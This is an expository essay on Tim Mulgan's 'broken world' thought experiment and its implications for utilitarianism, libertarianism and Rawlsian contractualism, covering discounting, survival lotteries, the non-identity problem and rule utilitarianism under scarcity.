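# Tim Mulgan's "Utilitarianism for a Broken World" and consequentialism under catastrophe

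## What is a broken world, and why would it trouble moral theory?

*Utilitarianism for a Broken World* (2015) is an article in the journal *Utilitas* by Tim Mulgan, a moral philosopher at the universities of St Andrews and Auckland. Utilitarians hold that morality is about promoting well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Mulgan asks what happens to utilitarianism and its rivals if climate change or something like it leaves the world with too little to meet everyone's basic needs. He argues that such a future would affect moral theory itself as well as its applications. Libertarians, who base morality on individual rights, and contractualists, who base it on what people could agree to, would face severe difficulties. Rule utilitarians judge acts by the moral code whose general acceptance or teaching would produce the most expected well-being. The case for their view may still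 succeed, but the resulting theory would be "less moderate and less liberal" than its current defenders might hope.

The 2015 article is part of a longer project. In *Future People* (2006), Mulgan developed an account of what people owe their descendants, starting from the ethics of having children. He presented it as a moderate theory that fits a wide range of plausible intuitions. He introduced the broken world in *Ethics for a Broken World* (2011), on which the article draws. He later applied the method to other futures, including digital and virtual ones in *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017) and, more recently, an "ending world" in which humanity faces unavoidable extinction in about two hundred years.

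Apart from a three-page preface, Mulgan's 2011 book *Ethics for a Broken World* consists of lectures by an imaginary professor living after the catastrophe, as Stephen Nathanson explains in a review. The course is called "Ancient Philosophy III", and the opening lecture, *Philosophy in the age of affluence* (2011), introduces two time-travellers, one going back to the affluent age and one coming forward from it. The students read Robert Nozick, John Stuart Mill and John Rawls much as present students read Aristotle, making allowances for the author's peculiar circumstances, and a historical note explains what a gun was. Mulgan writes in the preface that the book is not primarily about climate change, and that one main aim is to "highlight the contingency of our moral and political ideals". Nathanson distinguishes this from relativism, because the claim is that sound principles depend on the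 conditions people live in, not on what they happen to believe. The fictional form makes it hard to pin down Mulgan's own views, because the professor and the students do nearly all the talking, and they reach no verdict on rule utilitarianism.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post titled *Ethics For A Broken World*, called the idea "pretty laughable as futurism". Relying on a review by the philosopher Peter Singer, he objected that poor societies have almost never complained that their ancestors did too little for them. Their moral codes are mostly about how living people should treat each other. Hanson may well be right about what our descendants will talk about, but the argument about contingency depends only on the possibility that principles suited to a rich society might not suit a desperate one. Hanson himself expects a poorer future to bring back something closer to the morality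 of traditional farmers.

### The definition, and how likely it is

Rawls assumed what he called favourable conditions, under which a society can meet all basic needs without sacrificing any basic liberties. Political philosophers then argue about how to distribute what is left once those needs are met. A broken world lacks these conditions. Mulgan's essay for the Club of Amsterdam, *Utilitarianism for a broken future* (2010), describes a world without enough food, drinkable water and other resources to meet the population's basic needs. The climate is unpredictable, extreme weather is common, each generation is worse off than the last, and the affluent way of life is no longer an option. Some regions are worse than others, and some are uninhabitable. Marcus Arvan's *Justice as Fairness in a Broken World* (2014) quotes further details from Mulgan's book. People live only at higher latitudes,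 ration air, water, land and fuel, and never know whether a good spell will last for days or decades. In a bad spell they cannot grow enough food for even a minimal population.

Of these features, the shortage contradicts Rawls, while generational decline contradicts the belief in progress. Either could occur without the other, since a rich society might get slowly poorer for centuries and still feed everyone. The chaotic weather rules out the otherwise obvious remedy of a smaller population matched to a known food supply. Mulgan doesn't always include every feature, and in an article for the NZ Herald he leaves out the decline.

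In the 2010 essay, Mulgan writes that humanity currently has enough for everyone's needs, and he claims only that past and present behaviour *may* produce something like a broken world at some point. Nobody can reasonably be confident that this is false. In *Utilitarianism* (2020) he adds, plausibly, that the scenario involves no scientific impossibilities and no unrealistic expectations about how people behave. John Broome, a philosopher and former economist who was a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, observes in *Philosophy protects the climate* that emissions are still rising and that the world is on track for about three degrees of warming by the end of the century, which he describes as likely to be catastrophic. This makes Mulgan's scenario more credible but does not show how likely it is, because a catastrophe need not leave the world unable to feed itself.

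If a moral theory is supposed to guide people in the circumstances they may actually face, it has to handle a future that nobody can rule out. That doesn't settle how much people should give up now to avoid that future. Utilitarians weigh outcomes by their probability, and a future that nobody can rule out might have one chance in two of happening or one in ten thousand. In the NZ Herald piece, Mulgan avoids relying on probabilities, which people can always dispute. He proposes imagining a credible future and asking how present people could justify themselves to its inhabitants. He grants that the method is imperfect but thinks it better than nothing. That seems fair, but it leaves open how large a sacrifice is required.

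The world might already be broken in a wider sense, though it is not if we count only the needs of people now alive. For a utilitarian, the well-being of future people matters as much as anyone's, so "our" needs include theirs and "our" resources include the ones they will have. On Mulgan's wider definition, our world is broken if the combined resources cannot cover the combined needs and people must choose between present and future needs. But given an open-ended line of future people, any fixed stock of an irreplaceable resource will eventually fall short, which would make every possible world broken and the label useless. The definition is useful where meeting a basic need today leaves a basic need unmet later, and Mulgan leaves open whether that is our situation.

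### Why utilitarians could ignore the future

Utilitarians have always recognised that well-being is equally valuable whenever it occurs, so they had reason to think about future people. Yet until the late twentieth century they, like other moral philosophers, wrote mostly about contemporaries and the near future. Mulgan attributes this to three assumptions, which he calls optimism, similarity and convergence.

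Optimism is the belief that future people will be better off than present people. According to Rawls, just institutions, once established, should raise living standards modestly from one generation to the next. A broken future contradicts optimism by definition.

Similarity is the belief that the future will resemble the present in most morally relevant ways, so that principles worked out for one will also suit the other. Theories of justice for affluent societies mostly concern goods that are scarce relative to what people want. In a broken world, goods are scarce relative to what people need to stay alive, so a theory that assumes everyone can survive leaves out the main problem. A very good future could also undermine similarity. Mulgan discusses "post-scarcity" worlds in which technology could satisfy every desire at once, and thinks these would raise unfamiliar problems about power and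 about what is worth wanting.

Convergence is the belief that what is good for us is good for our descendants. If we build stable institutions, a thriving economy and a stock of scientific knowledge, both we and they gain. This assumption probably matters most in practice, because as long as it holds, nobody has to decide how much future people count. It fails if sacrifices now would make a broken future less likely or less severe. In *Answering to future people* (2016), Mulgan considers a generation that refuses to make such sacrifices on the grounds that they are too great to expect of anyone, and asks whether people in the broken future would accept that excuse.

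### Discounting

Someone might accept that the interests conflict but deny that distant ones matter much. Economists routinely value future goods less than present ones, a practice called discounting, and over long periods the effect is enormous. In Mulgan's example, a catastrophe is five hundred years away and the discount rate is 5 per cent a year. Spending one dollar today to avert it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost at least $137,466,652,006.

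Mulgan's figure comes from reducing the value of a loss by 5 per cent for each year of delay. A loss of D dollars in five hundred years then counts today as D × 0.95⁵⁰⁰, which equals one dollar when D = 1 ÷ 0.95⁵⁰⁰. Economists more often divide by 1.05 for each year, which gives a break-even loss of 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about $39 billion. The two methods differ by roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year, which compounds over five centuries to a factor of three and a half. Mulgan's point holds either way, since on both methods it would not be worth spending one dollar today to prevent a loss of thirty billion dollars in five hundred years. The choice of rate matters far more, since at 1 per cent, with the usual compounding, the break-even loss is about $145.

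Mulgan accepts several reasons for discounting future benefits. The future is uncertain, and an asteroid might leave nobody around to benefit. Future people may also have better technology, or be richer, in which case an extra dollar does less for them than for someone poor today. But he rejects pure time discounting, which makes future happiness count for less merely because it lies in the future. He treats temporal neutrality as one of only three commitments essential to utilitarianism. The others are that value is something to promote and that well-being alone makes outcomes valuable.

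The textbook formula, named after Frank Ramsey, keeps the two kinds of discounting apart:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in consumption per head, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A utilitarian of Mulgan's kind sets δ at zero, leaving aside the small chance of extinction. If η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, a dollar lost a century from now counts for about 14 cents today. If consumption instead shrinks by 1 per cent a year, g is negative and the same loss counts for about $2.73. Mulgan notes that the argument for discounting because our descendants will be rich becomes an argument for giving their losses extra weight if they will be poor. An analyst who applies a growth-based discount rate to a broken future is therefore assuming growth that such a future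 would not have.

Defenders of pure discounting often reply that people prefer benefits sooner. Similarly, William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman, two leading economists of climate change, recommended taking the discount rate from interest rates in financial markets. Broome answers that present markets do not reflect the preferences of future generations. He argues that even if value did come from preferences, it would be wrong to consider only some of the people affected.

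### Victims who would not otherwise have existed

Giving future people full weight is harder than refusing to discount them. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the field, showed why with a story that Mulgan retells. A society must choose between a safe, expensive energy policy and a cheaper one that involves burying nuclear waste at a site where earthquakes will pose no threat for hundreds of years but will later become a serious danger. The society chooses the cheaper policy, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation and kills thousands.

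The choice looks wrong, and the natural explanation is that it harmed the people who died. But the two policies would have led to different patterns of migration and different social lives. Under the safe policy, any given victim's parents would never have met, and might not have existed themselves, so she would never have been born. If her life was worth living, it is hard to say that the risky policy left her worse off. This is the non-identity problem. Anyone who thinks that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off has to conclude that burying the waste wronged nobody. The problem also arises for real policies, since, as Broome points out, serious action on climate change alters how many children people have, when they have them and with whom.

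Social contract theorists face a further difficulty, because nobody can bargain with people who will be born in five hundred years and have nothing to offer in return. Utilitarians avoid both difficulties "by ignoring them", as Mulgan puts it. They compare the two futures and prefer the one in which people are happier, whether or not the same people live in both.

The impersonal view has the advantage of solving Parfit's puzzle about the buried waste, but it raises a difficult question about population. If well-being counts regardless of whose it is, then on the simplest way of adding it up, creating a new happy person is as good as adding the same amount of well-being to an existing person's life. Broome reports that many people find this odd and regard adding people to the population as neutral.

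### Acts and codes

Impartiality on this scale also strengthens an old complaint about act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most expected well-being, counted impartially. In the 2010 essay, Mulgan imagines someone with ten dollars who could see a film or pay a charity to restore a person's sight. Donating obviously does more good, so an act utilitarian must give the money away, and the same reasoning applies to every further ten dollars from the cash machine. In a second example, a law officer in a frontier town can prevent a deadly riot only by hanging Bob, whom he knows to be innocent, and act utilitarianism requires him to do it.

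Rule utilitarians respond by evaluating moral codes first and acts only afterwards. The most influential version is Brad Hooker's, which Mulgan's fictional professor quotes in the lecture *Rule utilitarianism* (2011). On his view, an act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it, and the ideal code is the one "whose internalisation by the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" has the greatest expected value in terms of well-being. People who internalise a code feel motivated to follow its rules and disapprove of those who break them, as well as obeying it themselves, as Andrea Sauchelli explains in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness* (2025). Hooker takes the overwhelming majority to be 90 per cent, and he assumes ordinary people with the usual attachment to themselves and their families.

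The burdens of getting such people to accept a code count against it. A rule requiring people to give away every spare ten dollars would take so much effort to instil that a less demanding rule should do more good overall. A rule allowing officers to hang innocent people would make everyone less secure. Mulgan's own version tests codes by the results of teaching them rather than of their acceptance. The best code is the one that would have the best results, including the burdens of teaching it, if the present generation *tried* to teach it to the next.

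On either version, the ideal code depends on the circumstances. Nathanson reports that one of the students in the 2011 book says that if an affluent world becomes a broken one, different rules will yield the best results and people will need a new code. A rule utilitarian could accept this as the same principle applied to new facts. It is more troubling for those who use the method of reflective equilibrium and recommend the theory because its verdicts match their considered moral convictions, since they formed those convictions in favourable conditions. One such conviction is that a right is something a society must guarantee to everyone. A society that cannot keep everyone alive, and may have to hold a lottery to decide who survives, cannot make that guarantee.

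## What becomes of rights when not everyone can survive?

Suppose ten people share a tank holding twenty litres of water, and each needs four litres to live until the rain comes. If they divide the water equally, each gets two litres and all ten die. If they draw lots for five full shares, five live, and each of the ten has an even chance of surviving. Mulgan makes the general point in his Club of Amsterdam essay that it makes no sense to prefer an equal share that is too small to live on over an equal chance of an adequate share.

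The ten people cannot honour a universal right to subsistence, so Mulgan replaces it with an entitlement to a fair and equal chance of surviving. This works as a right in some ways, since anyone the organisers left out of the draw would have a legitimate complaint. But it is much weaker than a right to subsistence. If the tank held only eight litres, eight people would die, and none of them could complain as long as the draw was honest. The chance must also be as good as the group can make it, since pouring the water on the ground would give everyone an equal chance too.

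Mulgan uses "survival lottery" to mean a social procedure that decides who lives and who dies when not everyone can survive. In the 2011 book it is a permanent institution. Nathanson reports that the fictional professor compares it to the practice of Inuit communities, which he says had to decide at the start of each winter who would stay alive until summer. The broken society uses its lottery to match its population to an unpredictable food supply. This means designating particular people to die, which is harsher than the case of the tank, where people die of thirst.

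The arithmetic shows only that five people should get full shares. Choosing the five youngest or the five most useful would save just as many, so the case for drawing lots also needs an argument about fairness. Mulgan thinks such arguments still make sense, because utilitarians compare feasible institutions with each other, not with an unattainable ideal. The abstract of another of his articles, *Teoria etica e intuizioni in un mondo in frantumi* (2010), goes further and describes familiar notions such as rights and the ideal of equality as "no longer valid". The milder view seems more accurate, since drawing lots for water is a way of treating people as equals.

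### Property and the people who come later

The "severe difficulties" that Mulgan sees for libertarians concern property. His main target in the book is Robert Nozick, who held that people own something justly if they acquired it justly or received it by voluntary transfer from someone who did. Any such chain of transfers begins with someone taking something that nobody owned. Nozick limited these first acquisitions by adapting a condition from John Locke, which the lecture *The Lockean proviso* (2011) states as "I can justly acquire only if I leave enough and as good for others". In Nozick's version, others must not end up worse off than a certain baseline, and the condition still applies after the property changes hands. Nozick says owners may not use their property, "in coordination with others or independently of them", in a way that pushes other people below that baseline. Millions of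 people burning their own fuel could plausibly push others below it.

Whether ownership satisfies Nozick's Lockean proviso depends on the baseline. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* distinguishes two readings. On the undemanding reading, owning something is unjust if it leaves people worse off than they would have been in a world without any ownership. The demanding reading compares their situation with a world without that particular ownership, and is much harder for owners to satisfy. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, goes further and argues that the proviso implies that nobody owns any natural resources.

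Mulgan's professor needs only the undemanding reading. In *Nozick in a broken world* (2011), he says that an acquirer who foresees a broken future must be confident that nobody in it will be worse off than in a world without property, which is "a tall order". Some inhabitants of the broken world would rather have had a Stone Age life on an undamaged planet, an option that no longer exists. Nozick objected to paternalism, so he could hardly tell them they are mistaken about what is good for them.

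The lecture suggests, on Nozick's behalf, that a truly free society would never have a broken future, because behaviour that changes the climate is either irrational or a violation of property rights. The professor answers that this makes the gap between Nozick's ideal and affluent reality even wider. The reply also creates a problem for libertarians, because if emissions violate the property rights of the people they harm, respecting property might require stopping much of what people ordinarily do with their own.

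Libertarians could instead appeal to the non-identity problem and argue that the inhabitants of the broken world would never have existed without the industrial history that damaged it, so nobody made them worse off. But then Nozick's proviso protects hardly anyone beyond the next few generations, and owners may use up whatever they like. Nozick would keep his property rights but lose much of the condition meant to make them acceptable to everyone else. I think "severe difficulties" fairly describes that choice.

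### A contract for a broken world

The lecture *Rawls and the future* (2011) shows how much it matters that contractualists cannot bargain with distant people. Its test case is a time bomb, an action that benefits people now, devastates people in the far future and makes no difference to anyone in between. No generation has a reason of its own to object until the bomb goes off, so contractualists cannot protect distant people through a chain in which each generation bargains with its children. Some contractualists accept this result and say that we may care about distant people but owe them nothing as a matter of justice, which implies that planting such a bomb on a whim would not be unjust.

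Rawls's contract is hypothetical, so it doesn't depend on actual bargaining. He imagines people in an "original position", choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides facts such as their class, talents and religion. Since they might turn out to be anyone, they want what Rawls calls primary goods, which are useful whatever one's aims, such as liberties, opportunities and income. They also follow maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as possible. But Rawls assumed favourable conditions, and according to *Rawls in a broken world* (2011), he never extended his principles to a world without them.

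This complaint does not apply to every philosopher of Rawls's time. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen appears briefly in Mulgan's book as an "affluent thinker", but Qizilbash (2019), in *On "Affluent Philosophy" and Future Generations*, argues that some of Sen's work is highly relevant to the survivors, partly because it focuses on extreme deprivation and survival.

In the lecture, three graduate students speculate about what Rawls might have said, and the professor warns that they are not necessarily giving their own views. Student A proposes a "broken original position", in which people behind the veil know that their world cannot keep everyone alive and must choose a survival lottery. Reasoning by maximin, they adopt what student A calls the broken general conception. Everyone gets the most valuable lottery ticket that society can guarantee to all, and unequal tickets are acceptable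 only if the inequality benefits everyone. The prizes are bundles of primary goods.

With the tank, this normally gives everyone an even chance of four litres. But suppose that one of the ten can dig out eight more litres, but only if she drinks four litres first. If she enters the draw with everyone else, she wins half the time. Six of the other nine live if she wins and five if she loses, so each of the nine has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving. If the group guarantees her a share, six of the nine always live, which raises each one's chance to 67 per cent. Guaranteeing her a share is therefore to everyone's advantage, so the principle permits it.

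Student A also considers letting people choose their tickets. A Safe ticket gives a high probability of a small bundle, and a Risky ticket gives a lower probability of a larger one. The result might be a society of workers and aristocrats, where the aristocrats live better but die in greater numbers whenever the population has to fall. Student A thinks nobody would envy anyone else, because each person chose the ticket that suited them. A procedure for setting up such a lottery would count as just if people were "relaxed" about living under it.

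### Earning the right to live

Arvan argues that people in the broken original position would reject all of these lotteries. His paper appeared in the same 2014 issue of *Philosophy and Public Issues* as Mulgan and Pellegrino's *Replies to Critics*. He starts from Rawls's point that a rational agreement is one people would still keep once the veil lifts. Losing one of these lotteries can mean death, and few losers would accept that. The same problem arises when people choose their own tickets. In a famine the aristocrats would refuse to die, and in a long good spell the workers would ask why they should live only to thirty when aristocrats live to fifty. Some people might be willing to risk their lives hunting but not in any lottery. Arvan says he is probably one of them, and nobody behind the veil can rule out being like him.

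Most of this criticism would count against any arrangement for a broken world, since under each one somebody dies who would prefer an arrangement under which they lived. The worry about rebellion is more specific. Thomas Hobbes held that people may resist even their sovereign when their lives are at stake, and Mulgan's book suggests that a sovereign could cultivate a sense of honour or a concern for future generations, so that losers submit. Arvan replies that a significant number of frightened losers would be enough to make the system unstable. He supports this with the plot of *The Hunger Games*, which is weak evidence, but the point is plausible without it.

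His objection that student A assumes a lottery is the only option is stronger. Student A admits this, but points out that a follower of Rawls thought "only a fool" would not want to live in a liberal democracy. If Rawls could take democracy for granted, the student argues, a broken society can take its lottery for granted. As Nathanson explains, the students already judge the lottery to be reasonable and revise the original position to fit. Such an argument may help to choose between lotteries, but it gives no reason to hold a lottery in the first place.

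Arvan instead proposes a competition in which everyone would have an equal right and opportunity to earn food, water and medical care in proportion to how much they contribute to human survival. Someone who invents a way of growing crops in bad conditions would earn the most, and those who operate the invention would earn less. Society would need a formula for measuring contributions, perhaps based on lifespan, healthy working years and the overall survival rate. People who like lotteries could hold voluntary ones, provided these also contributed effectively to survival. Arvan claims that the scheme gives people as much control as possible over their own fate, and that by rewarding those who keep others alive, it enables more of the "losers" to survive than any other principle would.

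One problem is that shares in proportion to contribution can be too small to live on. If the ten people at the tank contribute equally, each earns two litres and they all die. They would need to break the tie, most obviously by drawing lots.

A worse problem concerns people who cannot contribute. Arvan discusses a paraplegic who is unable to hunt or help in any other way. (Many paraplegics could contribute a great deal, so the example has to stipulate that this one can't.) He accepts that this person would not earn enough to survive, but maintains that the scheme "indirectly maximizes" their odds along with everyone else's. Suppose the competition raises the supply from twenty litres to thirty-six, so that nine people live instead of five. The tenth, who contributes nothing, is certain to die, but would have had an even chance under the original lottery. This person benefits only if the supply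 reaches forty litres, which is enough for everyone. Arvan infers that each person has a better chance of surviving because more people survive, but this does not follow.

This matters because Mulgan accepts maximin for the sake of argument. Under that rule, people behind the veil should compare the worst position in each scheme, and having no chance of living is worse than having an even chance. If they averaged across positions instead, they could prefer the competition, since someone who does not know which of the ten people they are has a nine in ten chance of living. But a utilitarian would choose that way, and Mulgan is trying to show what Rawls's theory requires.

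Appealing to people's responsibility for how hard they work doesn't help either. Rawls thought that talent is a matter of luck, and that the capacity for effort largely is too. Arvan replies that this is among Rawls's more contested claims, and cites Susan Hurley's argument that people can be responsible for what they do with abilities they happened to receive. Her argument may justify giving less to a lazy farmer, but it can't justify giving less to someone for whom no amount of effort would make a difference.

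Student A's principle already offers the most attractive part of the competition, since it allowed the group to guarantee water to the woman who could dig for more. The competition also excludes people with nothing to offer, and I don't see why anyone following maximin would agree to that.

### Rights that utilitarians can adjust

Utilitarians explain rights differently. In the Club of Amsterdam essay, Mulgan describes rights as barriers that protect a sphere in which people may put themselves first even when they could do more good for others. People treat these barriers as non-negotiable in everyday life, but the reason for having them is impartial. People are more secure and freer, and therefore happier, in a world where everyone has such a sphere. Mulgan uses an idea from population ethics to say how far the sphere extends.

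The idea of a lexical threshold began as an answer to a problem of Parfit's. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Imagine a world A, in which ten billion people have wonderful lives worth, say, 100 units of well-being each, and a world Z, in which two trillion people have lives barely worth living, at one unit each. A contains one trillion units and Z contains two trillion, so Z is better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Many philosophers avoid it by setting a level of well-being, the lexical threshold, such that lives above it outweigh any number of lives below it. If the threshold is 50, no number of lives at one unit can outweigh the lives in A.

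It is hard to say why the threshold should be at 50. Parfit asks us to imagine a long series of possible lives, each slightly less desirable than the one before. Somewhere in that series there must be two neighbouring lives that hardly differ, yet one counts for incomparably more than the other, and any precise location for the break looks arbitrary. Parfit came to hold that the values of different lives are sometimes only roughly comparable, an idea that Qizilbash traces in part to Sen's remark that our value judgements may be imprecise. That makes the boundary imprecise but does not settle even roughly where it should be.

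Mulgan's solution is to treat the threshold as something that people project onto the world when they deliberate in a particular context, rather than as a fact about objective value. A threshold set for practical purposes can be harmlessly arbitrary, just as a society can set the voting age at eighteen without believing that anything remarkable happens on a person's eighteenth birthday. But we cannot then use the threshold to determine, independently of anyone's deliberations, whether A is better than Z. Mulgan accepts this because he thinks that our strongest intuitions here are about obligation, in particular that the people in A need not turn their world into Z. Rule utilitarians can agree, even if they think Z is better, because they deny that people must always maximise the good.

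The threshold then sets the limits of rights instead. When people deliberate, they may disregard options that would take them below it, however much good those options would do in total.

The threshold can move if deliberation sets it. Mulgan observes that people tend to think they need more, and have a right to more, as their resources grow. So a poorer future will seem broken to us long before anyone starves, because its inhabitants will fall below the threshold we set for ourselves. They may fall below it even if they have as much money as we do, if the loss of species, landscapes and cultures leaves them fewer worthwhile ways to live. They would presumably set a lower threshold for themselves. Nobody would claim a right to expensive medical care or a long life if hardly anyone could have them. In a world that cannot keep everyone alive, a threshold that applies to all cannot even include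 survival, and has to include a fair and equal chance of survival instead.

I find this realistic as a prediction, but it creates a problem. Suppose that each generation lives slightly worse than its parents did and sets its threshold slightly lower. No generation falls below its own threshold, yet after enough generations people might live in a way that the first would have found hardly better than Z. This is the same problem that the series of lives raised for fixed thresholds, now with a series of generations. Rights can protect people from this decline only if people have some reason to compare their own threshold with those of their descendants.

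In Mulgan's example, present people insist on seventy years of good health and the investment in medical technology this requires, which leaves their descendants with only a reasonable chance of fifty years of moderate health. He asks whether a life of seventy years is still a right and, if so, why we have that right when they do not. We can't justify the difference by saying that we can afford it, because in this example we can afford it only at their expense. He then asks the same question about survival. If guaranteeing our own basic needs would force our descendants to hold a survival lottery, perhaps we should share the risk through a lottery that covers both generations.

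Maximising total welfare does not always favour sharing the risk between generations. Suppose that sixty-four litres must last two generations of ten people each, with everyone needing four litres as before. If the first generation takes forty litres, all ten of its members live, and so do six of their descendants. If each generation takes thirty-two, eight people live in each. Sixteen people survive either way, so if their lives go equally well, the total gives no reason to prefer the second arrangement. The reason has to come from the demand for a common threshold, under which nobody can claim a guarantee that others must do without. In real cases the totals will usually differ, since a sacrifice now might save many more people later, or fewer. Mulgan says that balancing such needs is a task for "social deliberation, not philosophical decree", but the later generation cannot take part in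 that deliberation.

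## How must rule utilitarianism change?

Rule utilitarians usually defend their theory by reflective equilibrium, which means testing it against our considered convictions and revising either side where they conflict. They start from convictions that act utilitarians have to give up. Most people are confident that they may sometimes see a film when the ticket money would do more good elsewhere, and that an officer may not hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. Rule utilitarians then argue that the ideal code fits these convictions, because the alternatives would be too burdensome to instil or would leave everyone insecure. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker adds that people need firm assurance that others won't attack them, steal from them or break promises to them, and that they would have less of it if they knew everyone was trying to decide each case by what would do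 the most good.

A moral theory must do more than agree with our convictions, because a bare list of them would agree perfectly. Rule utilitarians claim to derive the whole list from one impartial concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), George Berkeley was arguably the first to hold such a view, arguing in 1712 that the common good should settle which rules we have and that in daily life we should simply follow them. A father who reads to his own children, and not to lonelier children down the road, may be following a rule that is good for children in general, and he doesn't have to think about that while he reads.

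The impartial justification matters because, as Mulgan explains in *Utilitarianism*, utilitarians are especially suspicious of principles that let people favor their own interests. We would probably believe that we may spend money on ourselves even if it were false, so the belief needs independent support.

### Convictions formed in affluence

In a broken world, the ideal code could conflict with our moral convictions, because the code would change with the circumstances while our convictions come from societies that could feed everyone. Nathanson observes that virtually all liberal, affluent thinkers would have condemned the survival lottery. If the lottery belongs to the best code for a broken world, rule utilitarians have to give up either that code or their conviction that the lottery is wrong.

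In the abstract of his 2010 article on theory and intuition, Mulgan describes a new ethics that can no longer rely on moral intuitions, however solid and deeply rooted. But reflective equilibrium requires some intuitions. By 2015, Mulgan more cautiously concluded that reflective equilibrium arguments for rule utilitarianism "may still be viable".

One way to keep them viable is to treat our convictions as conditional. Perhaps we know only that a society *that can feed everyone* must guarantee everyone's survival. Rule utilitarians can accept that and also explain why the guarantee lapses when food runs short. People who grew up with scarcity would presumably have convictions suited to it. If the best code for their world matched those convictions as well as the best code for our world matches ours, the theory would have passed a much harder test. Nobody can run that test, because the students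 who find the lottery reasonable are fictional and Mulgan decided what they think.

Rule utilitarians could also fall back on more general convictions that seem not to depend on wealth, such as that everyone's suffering matters. These are less open to doubt when resources are scarce, but act utilitarians accept them too, so they give no reason to prefer rule utilitarianism. The convictions that did give a reason were specific ones about what people may keep and what officials may not do, and scarcity puts those in doubt.

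### Less moderate, less liberal

A moral theory is moderate if it limits how much people must give up for others, and liberal if it protects their freedom to live as they choose. A society can lose either protection without losing the other. A ban on growing tobacco restricts freedom but requires no sacrifice from most people. A duty to give away half of one's income is a heavy burden, but it leaves people free to decide how to earn their income and spend the rest.

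The ideal code is moderate because teaching stricter rules would do more harm than the rules would do good, and scarcity changes how much good they do. Suppose that a rule requiring people to share all their spare food would do 5 units of good in a rich society, where few people are hungry, and that teaching it would do 8 units of harm. The ideal code leaves it out. In a broken world a spare meal may keep somebody alive, so the same rule might do 30 units of good, and the code would include it even if teaching it did 16 units of harm. Hungry people might be even harder to persuade, and if the harm rose above 30 units the code would leave the rule out again. So the theory becomes less moderate only if scarcity raises the benefits of strict rules by more than it raises the harm of teaching them. That seems likely but not certain.

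People who are not poor could also face greater demands. In Mulgan's example of the seventy-year lifespan, a rich generation may have to stop treating something as a right because insisting on it would shorten its descendants' lives.

The case for a "less liberal" code is clearest for food. In the Club of Amsterdam essay, Mulgan argues that in a broken world, any inefficiency in food production or diversion of work from necessities to luxuries leads to starvation. He thinks it extremely unlikely that liberty always maximises food production, even if it may generally make an economy more efficient. A farmer might want to replace her wheat with a vineyard, or give up farming to play the violin. In a rich society, her choice would mean a little less grain and some more wine or music, but where the harvest barely keeps people alive, somebody may die. The ideal code there might give the community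 a say in what she plants and whether she may leave farming.

This argument doesn't establish how many liberties people would lose. Officials who tell farmers what to plant also make mistakes, and in the twentieth century such officials caused some of the worst famines on record. A utilitarian might keep much economic freedom for that reason alone.

A rich society also doesn't have to become illiberal just because scarcity is possible. Mulgan argues in the same essay that although we can't predict what future people will choose, we can be reasonably confident that flexible liberal democratic institutions will be more useful to them than inflexible despotic ones. He also regards existing moral rules as stores of knowledge about well-being, and thinks we should replace them only when we are very confident that the new rules are better. But he recognises that bad rules can persist when the people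 they harm have no say, and future people have less say than anyone. For people alive now, then, the theory probably becomes less moderate well before it becomes less liberal. In *From Brad to worse*, Mulgan (2022) was still asking whether "moderate liberal consequentialism can survive into broken futures".

### ACT, RULE and INSTITUTION

If rule utilitarians must demand more, they lose part of their advantage over act utilitarians. In *Utilitarianism in a broken world*, a lecture in the 2011 book, three graduate students stage a debate between inhabitants of the broken world. ACT defends act utilitarianism, the total view and hedonism, which identifies well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain. RULE defends a moderate rule utilitarianism. INSTITUTION is interested in how utilitarians should evaluate institutions.

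RULE first asks whether ACT's theory is extremely demanding in a broken world. ACT agrees, but calls this "old news". The theory requires everyone always to perform the one action that best promotes total happiness, which was extremely demanding even in the most favourable conditions. Anyone who found the theory convincing in richer times should still find it convincing, and ACT thinks it has become more plausible.

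ACT is right that scarcity gives existing act utilitarians no reason to abandon their theory. Whether it gives anyone else a reason to adopt it depends on how close the two theories have become. If the ideal code requires people to share every spare meal, RULE can hardly object that ACT is too demanding. But Hooker's argument about trust also applies in a broken world, and may be stronger there. A family with four litres of water needs to know that a neighbour won't take it in the night after working out that her own children would benefit more. ACT could reply that a good act utilitarian would foresee the fear this causes and leave the water alone, but the family would still have to trust her to calculate correctly.

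The professor's earlier lecture, *Rule utilitarianism*, explains where INSTITUTION comes from. Rule utilitarians covered every aspect of human life, but some more modest utilitarians followed Jeremy Bentham's priorities and tried only to design public institutions that would maximise happiness. Their approach suits a broken world in one respect, because a survival lottery is a public institution that no individual could run alone. But a lottery works only if the losers submit and the officials refuse bribes, so its designers need to know what morality people have learned, which is the subject of RULE.

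### What to teach the next generation

In his 2017 article, Mulgan argues that current rule utilitarianism does not accommodate the distant future, and he builds a new version around the question "What moral code should we teach the next generation?" He also thinks utilitarians must approach the future collectively. To show why, his *Utilitarianism* gives the example of someone who could perhaps do the most good by making a vast fortune from fossil fuels and giving the profits to charity. A consistent act utilitarian would approve, but the results might be disastrous if everyone reasoned this way.

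Hooker asks what would happen if nine in ten people in every new generation had internalised a code. No actual generation can bring that about, because it can only teach the next one, whose members will learn some of what they are taught, ignore some of it and decide for themselves what to pass on. Mulgan's version of rule utilitarianism idealises only the teaching, not what happens afterwards.

Timothy Miller (2021), in *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching*, supports this kind of change. He argues that the standard case for defining the theory by acceptance wrongly assumes that compliance is the only alternative, and that the advantages claimed for acceptance actually favour teaching. In *Acceptance-based or teaching-based rule consequentialism* (2024), Sauchelli disagrees, concluding that teaching versions are no better, given the requirements the theory should ideally meet. Both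 versions count the difficulty of instilling a code against it, and for the broken world this matters more than the dispute between them.

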